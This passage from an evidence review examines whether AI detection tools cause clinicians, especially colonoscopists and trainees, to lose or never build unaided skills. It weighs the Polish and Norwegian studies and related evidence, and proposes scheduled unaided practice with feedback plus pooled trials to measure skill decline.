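The only clear change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while the tool was on. Their later figure of 36.3% was no better than their first once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues point out that both results could occur if doctors' attention lapses only while they are regularly using a tool. Their study could also have missed a real loss, since the uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. It also did not count polyps under 5 mm, which are the easiest to overlook.

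Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after a tool was introduced. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But three years of practice can improve doctors' detection regardless of the tool, and that improvement could hide some loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence on skill loss as inconsistent.

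### Trainees who never learn the skill

The Norwegian results also bear on never-skilling, the fear that trainees who always have a tool will not learn to work without it. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the tool but did not clearly keep that gain when working without it. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, long enough for ordinary practice to have improved their skills, yet the adjusted results showed no improvement. The tool could have slowed their learning, but some of them performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the study had no comparison group that trained without the tool.

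In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will wait for the tool's boxes instead of learning to search the bowel wall systematically. They cite a 2022 experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when a tool was on. That experiment measured doctors' eye movements during assisted examinations, not what they had learned.

The clearest experiment on learning was done with software engineers. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes this randomised study by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 engineers completed a coding task with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and had particular trouble finding and explaining errors in code. Clinicians checking a tool's output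 also need to find errors, but one coding task is weak evidence about a radiologist's five years of training.

In a survey of American health workers reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey did not measure their skills.

### Unaided practice

The usual proposal is for clinicians to work without the tool at regular intervals. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the tool off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that some change in skills is harmless, because doctors who put less effort into spotting polyps can put more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They say the change becomes dangerous if nobody maintains the skills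 needed when the tool fails or misleads.

No trial has shown that practising without the tool preserves skill. In the Polish study, doctors performed 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies (47%) without it. If their skill really declined, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. However, those were ordinary examinations in which nobody told the doctors what they had missed. Practice with feedback could work better, but that is also untested.

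In radiology, readers can practise unaided on past images, so no patient has to go without the tool. A department could give each reader 20 old examinations a month, including some with cancers that the tool missed, and reveal the diagnosis after each one. Trainees need more practice than this because they are still building the skill. Their programme should set a number of unaided readings for each stage of training and test them without the tool before they move on.

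In colonoscopy, saved videos can test whether a doctor recognises a polyp, but not whether the doctor moves the camera well enough to bring it into view, so some practice without the tool has to involve real patients. This may do patients little harm when the doctors are experienced, like those in Norway, who found no more polyps with the tool than without it. Inexperienced doctors could miss polyps with the tool switched off, so a supervisor should watch the examination.

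The department also has to measure whether doctors' unaided skill is declining. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in detection as large as the one in Poland, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period, far more than most doctors perform in a few months. Several hospitals could pool their results and randomly assign some doctors to monthly unaided practice with feedback. Comparing the two groups' unaided detection a year later would show whether the practice works, which comparing one group before and after could not.
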